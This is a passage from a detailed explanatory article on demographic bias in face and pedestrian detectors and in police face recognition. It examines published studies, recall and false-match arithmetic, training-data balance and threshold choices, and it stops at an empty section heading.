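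The way annotators draw boxes could also create a gap. Suppose an annotator includes the hair and draws a box 100 pixels wide and 125 high, and the detector draws a tighter box of 80 by 90 inside it. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,500, or 0.58, so the face counts as missed at a minimum IoU of 0.6 but as found at 0.5. If annotators draw looser boxes for one group, that group will seem harder to detect. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* also considers small faces, greyscale images and head pose as possible explanations.

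Dooley and colleagues suggest that women's hairstyles may affect face detection by changing how much of an image the whole head takes up, but they could not test this because their data recorded only faces.

The kiosk study has better evidence that the effects of other characteristics can be mistaken for an effect of sex. System B failed for 9.6% of men and 4.8% of women, but sex was no longer a predictor in the statistical model once skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age were included. For the Dlib detector, height had the largest effect. The predicted miss rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest volunteer to 22.8% for the tallest, perhaps because of the angle or position of a tall person's face in the picture. Men are taller on average, so a test of Dlib that recorded sex but not height would probably have found that it misses more men than women.

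The demographic mix of the training images may also contribute, but a difference in test results can't show that it does. Showing this requires experiments that change the training data.

### YOLO11 and whole people

A person detector can use clothing, posture and body shape as well as the face, so it may not miss the same people as a face detector. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used YOLO11, a general object detector from 2024, to find people in about 400 million web images. To check that the detector would not introduce bias, they measured its recall on two datasets with manually verified boxes, Phase (35,339 people) and FACET (49,551 people).

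On Phase, mean recall was between 0.82 and 0.83 for every group, slightly higher for men than for women and highest for people labelled White. On FACET, recall was instead higher for women and for people with darker skin. The researchers conclude that the differences reflect the datasets rather than a bias in the detector.

YOLO11's mean recall of 0.83 is an average over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, so it does not mean that the detector missed 17% of people. On Phase, YOLO11 found 98% of people at a minimum IoU of 0.5 but only 63% at 0.9, so most of the shortfall comes from boxes that differ slightly from the annotators' boxes. A one-point difference between groups could come entirely from box placement.

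The audit is good evidence against a large gap on web photographs at the settings Girrbach and colleagues used. They kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.25, a low threshold chosen to find as many people as possible. A gap could still appear at a higher threshold. The results by group cover only the "large" version of YOLO11, which found 95% of people on FACET at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 89% for the smallest version.

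The detector may most often miss people without a skin-tone label. About a tenth of the people in FACET have no such label. The skin-tone comparison leaves them out, and its average recall was about 3 points higher than that of the comparison by sex. If leaving them out explains the whole difference, their recall must be roughly 30 points below everyone else's. They may simply be small or hidden, but either way the skin-tone comparison excludes many of the difficult cases.

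### Pedestrian detectors and a revised result

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled each sufficiently large and visible pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult. Skin-tone labels were available for only one dataset, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues also used a single dataset in their 2019 study of skin tone.

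In the 2023 version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, which had a different title, the average miss rate (1 minus recall) was 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones, and 19.7 points higher for children than for adults. In the October 2024 version, the skin-tone gap was 0.44 points and not statistically significant, while the gap between children and adults was 20.1 points.

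The miss rates for individual detectors show where the earlier skin-tone result came from:

| Detector | Light-skinned, 2023 | Dark-skinned, 2023 | Children, 2023 | Children, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 48.9% | 44.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% | 30.8% | 26.6% |
| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
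| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost all of the 7.5-point gap. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the 2024 version, YOLOX and RetinaNet no longer have large gaps. In dry weather, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned and 3.5% of dark-skinned pedestrians, and RetinaNet missed 6.6% and 3.8%.

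Miss rates for children are identical in both versions for the four pedestrian-specific detectors but lower in 2024 for the four general ones, so the researchers probably reran or rescored the general detectors and kept the same labels. The 2023 figure for skin tone should no longer count as evidence that pedestrian detectors as a whole miss dark-skinned people more often.

In both versions, all eight detectors missed children more often than adults. In the 2024 version, Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points and a ratio of about 5. PRNet missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 17 points and a ratio of about 1.4. Faster R-CNN has the larger disparity by both measures, but it missed fewer than half as many children as PRNet.

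Size is the most likely reason that detectors miss children more often than adults. Children's boxes are smaller, and the pedestrians that the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are the same height would test this more directly. It would show whether a detector also has trouble with children because of their proportions or their rarity in its training data.

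The test included only 591 children and 19,524 adults. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with random subsets of the adults, some as small as a fifth of the total, and the gap remained significant for every detector, so it does not depend on having so many more adults in the test. The sample of children is still small, which matters when the researchers split the results further.

Across all eight detectors, the average gap in miss rate between children and adults was about the same in rain (21.6 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.3). In rain, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors, which Li and colleagues interpret as a possible reduction in bias. It probably lost significance because there were so few children in the rain data, not because bias fell. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would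 be if there were only 20 of them.

In the 2023 version, the detectors missed about 20% of both men and women in daylight. At night, they missed 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women. In the 2024 version, they also missed women more often than men at night. Face detectors usually miss men more often.

### Which differences recur?

The table compares the main results. The last row refers to the 2024 version.

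| Study | Skin tone | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooley and colleagues, six face detectors on degraded images | Darker worse with all six | Men usually worse | Oldest worse than middle-aged |
| *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, four face detectors | Disparities, but the worst group varied | Men worse with all four | Disparities, but the worst group varied |
| Cook and colleagues, OpenCV face detector | Darker worse | No separate effect | No separate effect |
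| Girrbach and colleagues, YOLO11 person detector | Small differences, opposite trends | Small differences, opposite trends | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, eight pedestrian detectors | No significant gap | Women worse at night | Children worse with all eight |

Face detectors often perform worse for people with darker skin, but not all of them do. Cook and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found this gap in several open-source face detectors on the WIDER FACE benchmark. The gap is largest for an outdated OpenCV method that is still easy to install. Developers download the Python package that includes it more than half a million times a day. The neural network in the kiosk study missed nobody, and YOLO11 had no consistent gap in detecting whole people.

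In several tests, face detectors did worse on older people, while pedestrian detectors did worse on children. Neither result implies the other, since an older pedestrian is about as tall as any other adult, and a child close to the camera can have a large face in the picture. The results for sex show no stable pattern.

There is little evidence on current face detectors. The newest one named in these studies, MogFace, dates from late 2021. YOLO11 is more recent, but its audit did not cover age, the characteristic with the most consistent detection gap among pedestrians.

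Poor light makes detection harder for almost everyone, but it does not reliably widen the gap between skin tones. In the 2021 test of commercial services, the odds of an error were 9% higher for darker-skinned people in bright light and only 3% higher in dim light. In the 2023 pedestrian study, the gap grew from 7.1 points by day to 9.7 at night, but the increase again came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. At night, the other six detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often than dark-skinned ones, by an average of 2 points.

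## What happens when the demographic mix changes?

Changing the mix of people a detector is used on changes its overall recall, and changing the mix in its training data can also change its recall for each group.

Overall recall is each group's share of the faces, *w*, multiplied by that group's recall, *r*, and summed over the groups:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

For example, Moussi and colleagues trained a face detector without any Black faces. Its recall was 0.911 for Asian faces, 0.835 for Black faces, 0.920 for Indian faces and 0.900 for White faces. The formula gives its overall recall for three different crowds:

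| Faces in the crowd | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 70% White, 10% from each other group | 0.897 |
| 25% from each group | 0.892 |
| 70% Black, 10% from each other group | 0.858 |

All three rows use the same detector, which misses about 103 of every thousand faces in the first crowd and 142 in the last. The first crowd's demographic mix is close to that of the researchers' own dataset, so a test on images like theirs would understate the detector's miss rate in the mostly Black crowd.

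### Leaving a group out of training

The detector comes from experiments with WIDER-FAIR, for which one annotator labelled faces from the WIDER FACE benchmark. Moussi and colleagues dropped every image with a face that was extremely blurred, almost entirely hidden or smaller than 0.15% of the picture, or that the annotator could not classify.

The paper counts 16,256 annotated images, but this is probably the number of faces. The counts by ethnicity and sex add up to that total, even though many photographs show several people. Also, as Yang, Gupta and colleagues note in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* (2022), only half of the benchmark's 32,203 images have public face boxes.

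The researchers trained YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, on all groups and then with one group left out at a time. Within each experiment, the training sets had the same number of images and the test set stayed the same. The test images had a similar range of difficulty for every group. Each figure below is the mean of three training runs, averaged over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.65. Disparity is the standard deviation of the groups' recalls.

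| Left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.025 |
| Black faces | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Indian faces | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.021 |

When the training data included all groups, disparity was 0.024. Leaving out Black faces raised it to 0.033, and recall for Black faces was 2 to 3 points lower than in the other two rows. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not visibly worsen detection of either group. The detector found 92% of Asian faces without having trained on any, so it must have learned most of what it needed from the other groups' faces.

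Overall recall falls by 3.8 points when both the crowd and the detector change. It is 0.896 for the detector trained without Asian faces on the mostly White crowd, and 0.858 for the detector trained without Black faces on the mostly Black crowd. Changing only the crowd lowers recall by 2.3 points, and then changing the detector lowers it by another 1.5.

Most of the recall gap for Black faces was there even when training included them. Their recall was 4 to 5 points below the average of the other three groups, compared with 7.5 points when training left them out. Black faces made up only about a tenth of the dataset, so the experiment can't show whether an equal share would close the gap. No run left out White faces, by far the largest group. The paper doesn't report how much the three runs varied, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

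### When a smaller disparity is no improvement

Moussi and colleagues repeated the experiment by sex:

| Training faces | Recall, women | Recall, men | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.015 |
| No women | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.007 |
| No men | 0.788 | 0.711 | 0.038 |

Leaving out women's faces halved the disparity, but only because the detector got worse at finding women. Recall for men hardly changed. A developer who chose the detector with the lowest disparity would therefore choose one that is worse for women and no better for men. (Recall is lower here than in the ethnicity experiment, perhaps because leaving out about half the faces required smaller training sets.)

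The same thing can happen in face recognition. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained a recognition network on BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with about 7,000 people from each of four ethnic groups, and then left out one group at a time. The table shows each model's accuracy at determining whether two photographs showed the same person.

| Left out of training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
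|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 1.05 |
| African | 80.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 5.79 |
| Asian | 92.3% | 84.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 4.31 |
| Caucasian | 91.9% | 92.8% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 0.86 |
| Indian | 92.1% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 1.83 |

The model trained without Caucasian faces has the smallest spread in accuracy, but it is less accurate than the full model for all four groups. Leaving out a group removed a quarter of the training images, which probably explains the losses of up to one point in the remaining groups but can't explain the loss of almost 13 points for African faces.

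Leaving a group out of training harmed face recognition much more than detection. Recognition errors on African faces nearly tripled, from 7.1% to 19.8%, while the share of Black faces that YOLOv5 missed was only about a fifth higher. A likely reason is that a detector relies on what all faces have in common, whereas a recognition model has to learn what distinguishes one member of a group from another.

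### Does balanced training data equalise errors?

Equal numbers of training images for each group usually do not produce equal errors. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, tested this with six identification models (three networks, each with two training methods). Every training set had 70,000 photographs of 3,967 celebrities, and only the proportion of men and women varied. The test set had equal numbers of each. A search counted as correct if the most similar other photograph in the test set showed the same person. These are the results for one of the most accurate models:

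| Men in training | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Women's error rate / men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 1.54 |
| 90% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 2.37 |
| 100% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 3.53 |

When the training data had equal numbers of men and women, all six models made 1.5 to 1.6 times as many errors on women as on men. The error rates were about equal when only 10% of the people in the training data were men. For the model in the table, this was because accuracy fell on men, while accuracy on women was almost the same as with balanced training.

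Untrained networks with random weights also identified men more accurately than women on a balanced test, so training is not the only source of the difference. The photographs themselves must differ in some way that makes men easier to match.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Albiero and colleagues, who trained networks on equal numbers of men and women from two other collections. According to Cherepanova and colleagues, balancing reduced the accuracy gap but did not eliminate it.

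Early work on ethnicity reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) varied the shares of four groups and found that equal shares did not give the highest average accuracy, and that several mixes that included African faces had a smaller variance than the equal mix. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) compared a balanced dataset with a larger, unbalanced one. The spread between groups was similar, but the larger dataset gave lower error rates for every group.

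Newer results depend on the kind of error and the test. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on BUPT-Balancedface and on a larger, unbalanced dataset from the same source. They measured inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. RFW and BFW are test sets with balanced ethnic groups.

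| Test set | Training data | Correct matches accepted | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | Balanced | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RFW | Unbalanced | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| BFW | Balanced | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BFW | Unbalanced | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Training on the unbalanced dataset made missed matches more equal across demographic groups on both test sets, perhaps because that dataset was larger. On BFW it made false matches much less equal, and on RFW it made no difference to them. However, the RFW figures for false matches are very imprecise. Across all the models in the paper, these figures fall only on values spaced about 0.06 apart, as they would if there were 11 false matches in total. One more or one fewer false match in a group could therefore noticeably change the result.

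*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin et al., 2026) avoided this problem by comparing all pairs of RFW images within each group, which gave about 50 million non-matching pairs per group. It used the same threshold for every group, chosen so that one in a thousand comparisons between different Caucasian people was a false match. The table shows how many times higher the false match rate was for the other groups, with the same type of network and training method.

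| Training data | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface | 6.15 | 1.66 | 4.01 |
| Glint360K (large, unbalanced) | 8.82 | 7.69 | 5.96 |

The model trained on balanced data had smaller gaps, especially for Asian faces, but its false match rate for African faces was still six times the rate for Caucasian faces. The datasets also differ in size and content, so balance may not explain the whole improvement.

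Many studies instead report the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. By that measure, models trained on large unbalanced datasets look about as fair as those trained on balanced ones. But the measure gives each group its own best threshold, while a real system normally has one threshold for everyone. Bultygov and colleagues also show that the disparity can be reduced without retraining, by adjusting each similarity score according to how densely other people's faces surround the two being compared in the model's feature space. For the balanced model, this reduced the African ratio from 6.15 to 1.43 and the Indian ratio from 4.01 to 1.03.

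Synthetic faces make it easy to build a large balanced dataset. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among racial groups. Averaged over five benchmarks, this ratio was 1.10 for a model trained on the paper's balanced synthetic data and 1.53 for one trained on an earlier synthetic dataset. However, the model trained on the balanced data was less accurate overall, and the ratio can fall just because every group's errors increase. For example, if two groups' error rates rise from 2% and 3% to 12% and 13%, the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.1.

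*FairTalking-Bench* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison from deepfake detection, a related task. Its balanced and unbalanced training sets have the same number of videos and people and the same mix of deepfake generators. Balanced training made detection more accurate and reduced disparities.

Equal numbers of images per ethnic group may also be the wrong target. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that the images within a group are not equally useful for training, and replaces the fixed categories with continuous scores. Its three ways of balancing data with these scores reduced two measures of bias.

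There is less evidence for detectors. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on street images with about 3.5 times as many labelled light-skinned pedestrians as dark-skinned ones. They then gave errors on dark-skinned pedestrians up to ten times the usual weight in training. With ordinary training, average precision at a minimum IoU of 0.75 was 59.8% for light-skinned pedestrians and 53.5% for dark-skinned ones, a gap of 6.3 points. With triple weight, the scores rose to 63.4% and 58.3%, and the gap narrowed to 5.1 points. With tenfold weight, the gap was 5.8 points. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, there was hardly any gap even with ordinary training.

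Both groups improved, so the extra weight may simply have made training focus more on people in general. The validation set had only 100 dark-skinned pedestrians, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the average precision for this group could be off by as much as 17 points as a result. A one-point change in the gap is far too small to establish with so few people.

Yang, Gupta and colleagues applied the same idea to face detectors. They weighted each training face by the smallest group's share of the faces divided by the share of the face's own group. If the smallest group makes up 10% of the faces, a face from a group that makes up 40% gets a weight of 0.25. They report that this and four other methods reduced disparities, by amounts that varied with the detector, the demographic attribute and the difficulty of the faces.

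### Reweighting a test to a new crowd

An operator who knows a detector's recall for each group can estimate its overall recall on a new crowd by weighting each group's recall by that group's share of the crowd. This is called reweighting, and it is valid if each group's recall stays the same. Yang, Gupta and colleagues weight all groups equally so that the largest groups in WIDER FACE do not dominate the result.

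Reweighting by group works for recall but not for precision, because a false detection on a wall or a tree belongs to no demographic group and so has no group share to multiply by. The test must also include faces that detectors tend to miss, since reweighting can't correct for faces that were never in it. Yang, Gupta and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of face detection used datasets whose makers had found the faces with a detector.

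Reweighting each group's recall by its share of the new population fails when conditions such as lighting also change. Suppose a detector finds 95% of faces in daylight and 75% in dim light, regardless of group. In the test set, 90% of group A's faces but only 50% of group B's are in daylight, so recall is 93% for A and 85% for B, a difference due entirely to lighting. For a street where the two groups are equally common, reweighting gives 89%, but actual recall is 95% in daylight and 75% in dim light.

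Lighting can change the gaps between groups in real tests too. In the two daytime-only datasets in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, miss rates for men and women differed significantly in only one of the 16 detector-dataset pairs. At night, miss rates are higher and a gap between men and women appears. Reweighting the daytime results by sex would not predict either change.

In the test by Wilson and colleagues, average precision was higher for light-skinned pedestrians by day (57.2% against 54.6%) but higher for dark-skinned pedestrians at night (50.8% against 43.3%). The reversal may be due to chance, because the night images included only 15 dark-skinned pedestrians.

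Camera position also matters. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight pedestrian detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, and found that hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A camera pointed across a row of parked cars could therefore miss more people than one with a clear view, even if the same people walk past both.

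An evaluator can measure recall separately for each combination of group and condition, such as group B at night, and weight those figures instead. This requires many more faces, because each combination needs enough for a reliable estimate.

Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty from small groups. Suppose a test contains 900 faces from group A and 100 from group B, and recall is 95% for A and 80% for B. Overall recall is 93.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the results are reweighted to a street where 70% of faces are from group B, recall drops to 84.5% and the margin grows to 5.5 points, because the estimate now depends mostly on 100 faces.

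### When group error rates depend on the mix

In face identification, a group's error rate can change simply because the mix of people in the reference database changes. Cherepanova and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of men and women, then varied the mix in the test set, which also served as the database. One model correctly identified women in 94.0% of searches when women made up 10% of the test set, and in 90.5% when they made up 90%. Models rarely confuse men with women, so each additional woman in the database adds a possible wrong match mainly in searches for other women. Reweighting with fixed error rates does not account for this effect.

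Adding photographs of the same people has the opposite effect, because it gives each search more chances to find the right person. With equal numbers of men and women, the same model's accuracy for women rose from 76.6% to 89.3% as women's share of the photographs rose from 20% to 80%.

Developers often split one collection at random into training and test data, which gives both a similar demographic mix and can hide a disparity. A model trained on data in which 90% of the people were men had an error rate 2.74 times as high for women as for men in a balanced test, but only 1.46 times as high when the test was also 90% men. The model was worse at identifying women because it had seen few of them in training, but the second test had fewer women to confuse them with.

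## How often are people who are not on a watchlist matched to someone who is?

In the experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues, every person searched for was also in the database, so every search had a correct match. Police have to deal with the open-set problem, where the person they search for may not be in the database. For example, a face on a shop's security camera may belong to someone who has never been arrested, and the search should then return an empty list.

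Who a false match harms depends on how police use the software. In live recognition, the software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers may stop a stranger who resembles someone on it. In retrospective recognition, police compare a picture from a past crime with stored photographs. A false match then doesn't directly affect the person in the picture, but the person whose stored photograph the software returns may become a suspect.

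The error rate of live facial recognition depends on whether false alerts are counted as a share of all alerts or of all faces scanned. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. The ten false alerts are about 0.5% of all alerts, so the 0.0003% must be a share of all faces scanned, roughly 3 million. An officer responding to an alert therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of stopping the wrong person, though the risk of a false alert for any one passer-by is far smaller.

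### Why a larger database needs a stricter threshold

Every enrolled face adds another chance of a false match, so when the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is small, doubling the database nearly doubles it. If comparisons are independent and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of a false match, the FPIR is 1.0% for 100,000 faces, 9.5% for 1 million and 63% for 10 million. The FPIR grows more slowly as it gets larger because a search that returns several wrong people counts as only one false positive.

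In real databases, comparisons are not independent. Two photographs of the same person resemble the same strangers, so the second adds less risk of a false match than a photograph of someone new. Strangers also vary in how many enrolled people they resemble, from none to many, which makes the average FPIR level off earlier as the database grows than it would if comparisons were independent.

A larger database has little effect on the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a fixed threshold, because it does not change the score of the right person's photograph. The TPIR falls when the operator raises the threshold to limit false positives. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 2.7% to 0.2%, a factor of about 13, and lowered the TPIR from 99.0% to 97.4%. If the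 FPIR grows in proportion to the database, an operator who uses 0.80 and enrols 13 times as many faces would have to raise the threshold to about 0.85 to keep the FPIR at 2.7%, and would then miss 1.6 more matches per hundred mated searches.

### The test of the Police National Database algorithm

British police forces use Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5, to run retrospective searches on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the laboratory to test the software, and the published report dates from October 2025.

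The test used 401 people aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They appear in 3,914 pictures, some in the style of custody photographs and others taken with phones and ordinary cameras. The reference database consisted mainly of about 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 people, with about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or White).

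For the mated searches, the laboratory enrolled one picture of each participant and searched with the other 3,513. For the non-mated searches, it searched with all 3,914 pictures, each time with that participant's reference image removed from the enrolled set. Because the same people served as both enrolled people and strangers, differences between participants can't explain the difference in results between the two kinds of search.

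With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two. It could not process the picture in the remaining search. Accuracy was almost identical for every group, but differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
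| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, FPIR was 0.04% for White participants, 4.0% for Asian participants and 5.5% for Black participants. Among Black participants, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The software returned a false candidate less often for Black men than for Asian men or Asian women at this threshold. At 0.70, however, its FPIR for Black men was three times that for White men.

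At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives for any group, but the TPIR fell to 87% for Black participants, compared with 91% for White and 98% for Asian participants. It was lowest for Black men, at 83%. A stricter threshold therefore removes false positives, which mostly affect Black women, but adds missed matches, which are most common for Black men. The two errors also harm different people, since a missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false positive can lead police to an innocent person.

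A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these pictures, with an overall TPIR of 97.4% and an FPIR of 1.2% in the worst-affected group. The laboratory considered the remaining differences in FPIR too small to test for statistical significance.

The size of the disparity is less certain than its existence. For White participants, the standard error of the FPIR at 0.80 equals the rate itself, 0.04%, as happens when one person accounts for all the false positives. The rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for White women at 0.80, but about 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70. Over the same thresholds, the gap grows from 10 to 35 to 57 percentage points. The rate for Black women at 0.80 has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for White women.

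The FPIR also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Part of this gap may come from the database rather than the algorithm. The laboratory balanced the reference images by sex and ethnicity but not by age. Half of them show people between 22 and 40, so a 60-year-old had far fewer enrolled people of about the same age to be confused with.

Conditions in the test were easier than in most police work. The pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the participants' eyes. The laboratory notes that poorer pictures can change the scores of both correct and incorrect matches, so a threshold chosen on good pictures may not suit security footage. Some people also look too alike for any threshold to separate them. The participants included a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were in the range typical of two photographs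 of one person. The laboratory left those comparisons out of the FPIR.

The database was also about a hundred times smaller than the national one. Even if the 3,914 searches were independent, finding no false positives is compatible with a true FPIR of nearly 0.1%. If that rate grew in proportion to the database, it would be about 8% for 19 million images. A national search at the same threshold of 0.90 could therefore produce false positives, even though this test found none.

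### How the mix of people searched changes the result

The participants included roughly equal numbers of men and women and many people from each ethnic group, but the people police search for are a different mix. The laboratory therefore reweighted the non-mated searches to match two populations: the residents of England and Wales recorded in the 2021 census, and the people arrested there.

When the groups are equal in size, a search for someone not on the watchlist has a 0.34 chance of returning a match at a threshold of 0.70, close to the simple average of the six rates in the table (0.35). In the arrest mix, White men make up 69.2% of the people searched for and have an FPIR of 8.4%, so they account for about 58 false positives per thousand searches (0.692 × 0.084 ≈ 0.058).

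| Group | Share of arrests | FPIR at 0.70 | False positives per 1,000 searches, by group searched | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 48.0% | 3 | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 38.6% | 28 | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 71.6% | 7 | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 26.8% | 23 | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14.9% | 20 | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 8.4% | 58 | 29% |

The false positives column adds up to 139 per thousand, or 0.14. The laboratory reports 0.13, and the difference may come from how it averaged over pictures and people. For the census mix, it reports 0.15. The last column gives the laboratory's estimate of who would be returned as the best match in these searches. It differs from the previous column because some false matches are between people in different groups.

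All three calculations use the same algorithm, threshold and database, but they differ greatly in who is falsely returned. Black women's share of the false top candidates falls from 37% with equal groups to 9% with the arrest mix, while White men's share rises from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched can affect equitability more than algorithmic bias does.

That is correct about the totals. If police search mostly for White men, many of the people they wrongly consider will be White men, even if the software is most accurate for that group. Replacing the algorithm therefore can't by itself equalise the number of false candidates, because an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would still return more people from whichever group police searched for most.

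But the remark does not excuse the algorithm's own disparity. A search with a picture of an unenrolled Black woman has a 71.6% chance of returning someone at a threshold of 0.70, regardless of who else police search for that day. The drop from 0.34 to 0.13 comes only from giving more weight to White men, for whom the software already made few errors, and doesn't make a false match less likely in any given search.

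In the arrest mix, Asian and Black people are 17.5% of those searched for but 56% of the false top candidates. Some of that excess comes from the test database, in which two-thirds of the images show Asian or Black people. With no threshold, when every search returns someone, they are already 37% of the false top candidates. The threshold raises their share to 56% because false matches for these groups tend to score higher and so are more likely to pass it.

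The mix of searches depends on which offences police investigate, where cameras stand and which pictures officers choose to submit. POST cites a warning from Amnesty International that biased technology will worsen existing discrimination. The reweighting can show how the two sources of inequality combine, but it can't show that the arrest mix is fair.

### How the mix of people enrolled changes it

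Most false matches are between people of the same demographic group, so members of any group that is over-represented in the database are more likely to be falsely matched. *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021), a survey of experts, calls this the watchlist imbalance effect.

*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) studies the effect with a mathematical model and experiments, and concludes that a system can be equitable in verification but not in identification. Suppose the false match rate of a single comparison is 1 in a million between two men or between two women, and zero between a man and a woman. One-to-one checks then treat the sexes identically. But if a watchlist contains 90,000 men and 10,000 women, the FPIR is 8.6% for an unlisted man and 1.0% for an unlisted woman.

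The laboratory's test removed most of this effect for sex and ethnicity by balancing its database. This helps in testing the algorithm but makes the results a poor guide to the rates police would see. Suppose the national database's 19 million images have the same mix as the arrests, and that false matches occur only within a group. The database would hold about 190,000 images of Black women, 6 times as many as in the test, and 1.4 million of Asian men, 46 times as many.

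If comparisons were independent, the FPIR at 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women, from 5.3% to about 92% for Asian men, and from 0.4% to about 20% for Black men. These figures are illustrative and probably too high, because a few participants seem to have caused many of the false matches. Still, they show that the group with the highest rate can change, from Black women in the balanced database to Asian men in the unbalanced one.

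*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* suggests two remedies for future research. One is a threshold that varies with the demographic group of the faces compared. In the example with 90,000 men, a stricter threshold for men could equalise the FPIR by cutting their false match rate to a ninth, but it would also lower their TPIR. The system would need a record or an estimate of each person's group, and wrong estimates would lead to the wrong threshold.

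The other remedy is to balance the database with synthetic faces. Adding 80,000 artificial women to the example would raise the FPIR for women to 8.6% and leave the rate for men unchanged, so the rates would become equal only because women were falsely matched more often. If an operator discarded matches to synthetic faces, the false matches to real people would be as unequal as before, unless the synthetic faces had pushed some real ones off a short candidate list. Removing people who no longer need to be on the watchlist avoids these problems, because it lowers the FPIR without changing the threshold.

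### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

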